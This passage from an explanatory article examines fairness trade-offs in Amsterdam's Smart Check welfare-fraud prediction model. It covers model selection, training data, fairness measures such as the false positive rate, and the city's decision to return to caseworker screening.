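A developer can often reduce a gap without losing much accuracy, because two models can make about the same number of mistakes but about different people. The developer might train 50 versions, keep those within one percentage point of the best accuracy, and choose the one with the smallest gap. Rodolfa and others, cited by Bell and colleagues, found fairer models in four public policy problems with almost no loss in the share of flags that were correct.

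Narla's law school test also shows that the loss of accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of model. Three types of model closed almost the whole gap in predicted pass rates between racial groups, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, another 14.8, and the third only 1.0. The comparison is imperfect because the cutoffs had changed purpose here too, and the third model did little to equalise error rates in a separate test. Still, a developer who had tried only the first model would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy had to be lost to close the gap.

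When a developer compares 50 models and chooses the one with the smallest measured gap, that gap is likely to be small partly by luck, so the developer has to test the chosen model on new cases. Amsterdam's experience suggests that those cases should come from live applications, with no consequences for the applicants until the results are known.

Better training data could help on every measure, because the measures conflict less as predictions get closer to perfect. Amsterdam's 3,400 cases came from investigations, so the model learned little about applications that nobody had found suspicious. The city could have drawn applications at random and had two investigators judge each one without seeing the applicant's name or nationality. This would have given it a more realistic base rate and an estimate of how often investigators disagree. It would also have meant examining many honest people,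 which Amsterdam had reason to avoid, having visited every applicant at home until 2007.

Other researchers question whether base rates should be treated as fixed. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes correcting the data to describe a world in which the groups have equal base rates, which removes the conflict between fairness measures. This makes sense if the recorded difference comes from injustice, but someone has to decide whether it does, and a model trained on the corrected data may predict real outcomes less accurately.

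*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts from the fact that people respond to how a system classifies them. If complying with a rule is generally harder for one group, a system may be able to have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags only if the consequences of a flag differ between groups. Different penalties for the same mistake would be hard to defend, so making compliance easier seems better. If Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes because they misunderstood the form, a translated form could bring the base rates closer together and spare some of them an investigation.

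### Choosing the measure by the harm

When a conflict remains, an agency should choose its measure according to who suffers from a mistake. Wrong flags matter most when a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, but missed cases may matter more when it leads to extra help, such as tutoring for pupils at risk of failing. An investigator deciding how much to trust a flag needs the false discovery rate, and if that rate differs between groups, she may learn to take flags on one group less seriously.

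Amsterdam was right to focus on wrongful investigations, but the false positive share was a questionable way to measure them. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. Suppose the share had been 15% for both groups, with the base rates in the city's test. Among applicants with nothing wrong, the model would still have flagged 37% of those who were non-Dutch (0.15/0.403) but only 28% of those who were Dutch (0.15/0.530). An honest applicant would probably care more about this second measure, the false positive rate, because it is her chance of being wrongly flagged.

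The city could also have set a ceiling on the rate of wrongful flags for every group, similar to Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum standards. Wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants wouldn't have helped it meet that ceiling. But a model that flagged nobody would meet it, so the city would also have needed a target for finding mistakes. If no version of the model met both, the city could have abandoned it.

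### Back to the caseworkers

Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte, and then returned to having caseworkers do the first screening. According to the city's own analysis, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, because that process has its own biases.

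Stopping was still defensible because the pilot had increased the number of investigations without clearly improving their results, and officials couldn't rule out discrimination. De Zwart and the Participation Council also objected to using people's data to predict who needed investigating, whatever the error rates were. But the city now had a measurement of bias in its own staff, which few agencies have. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
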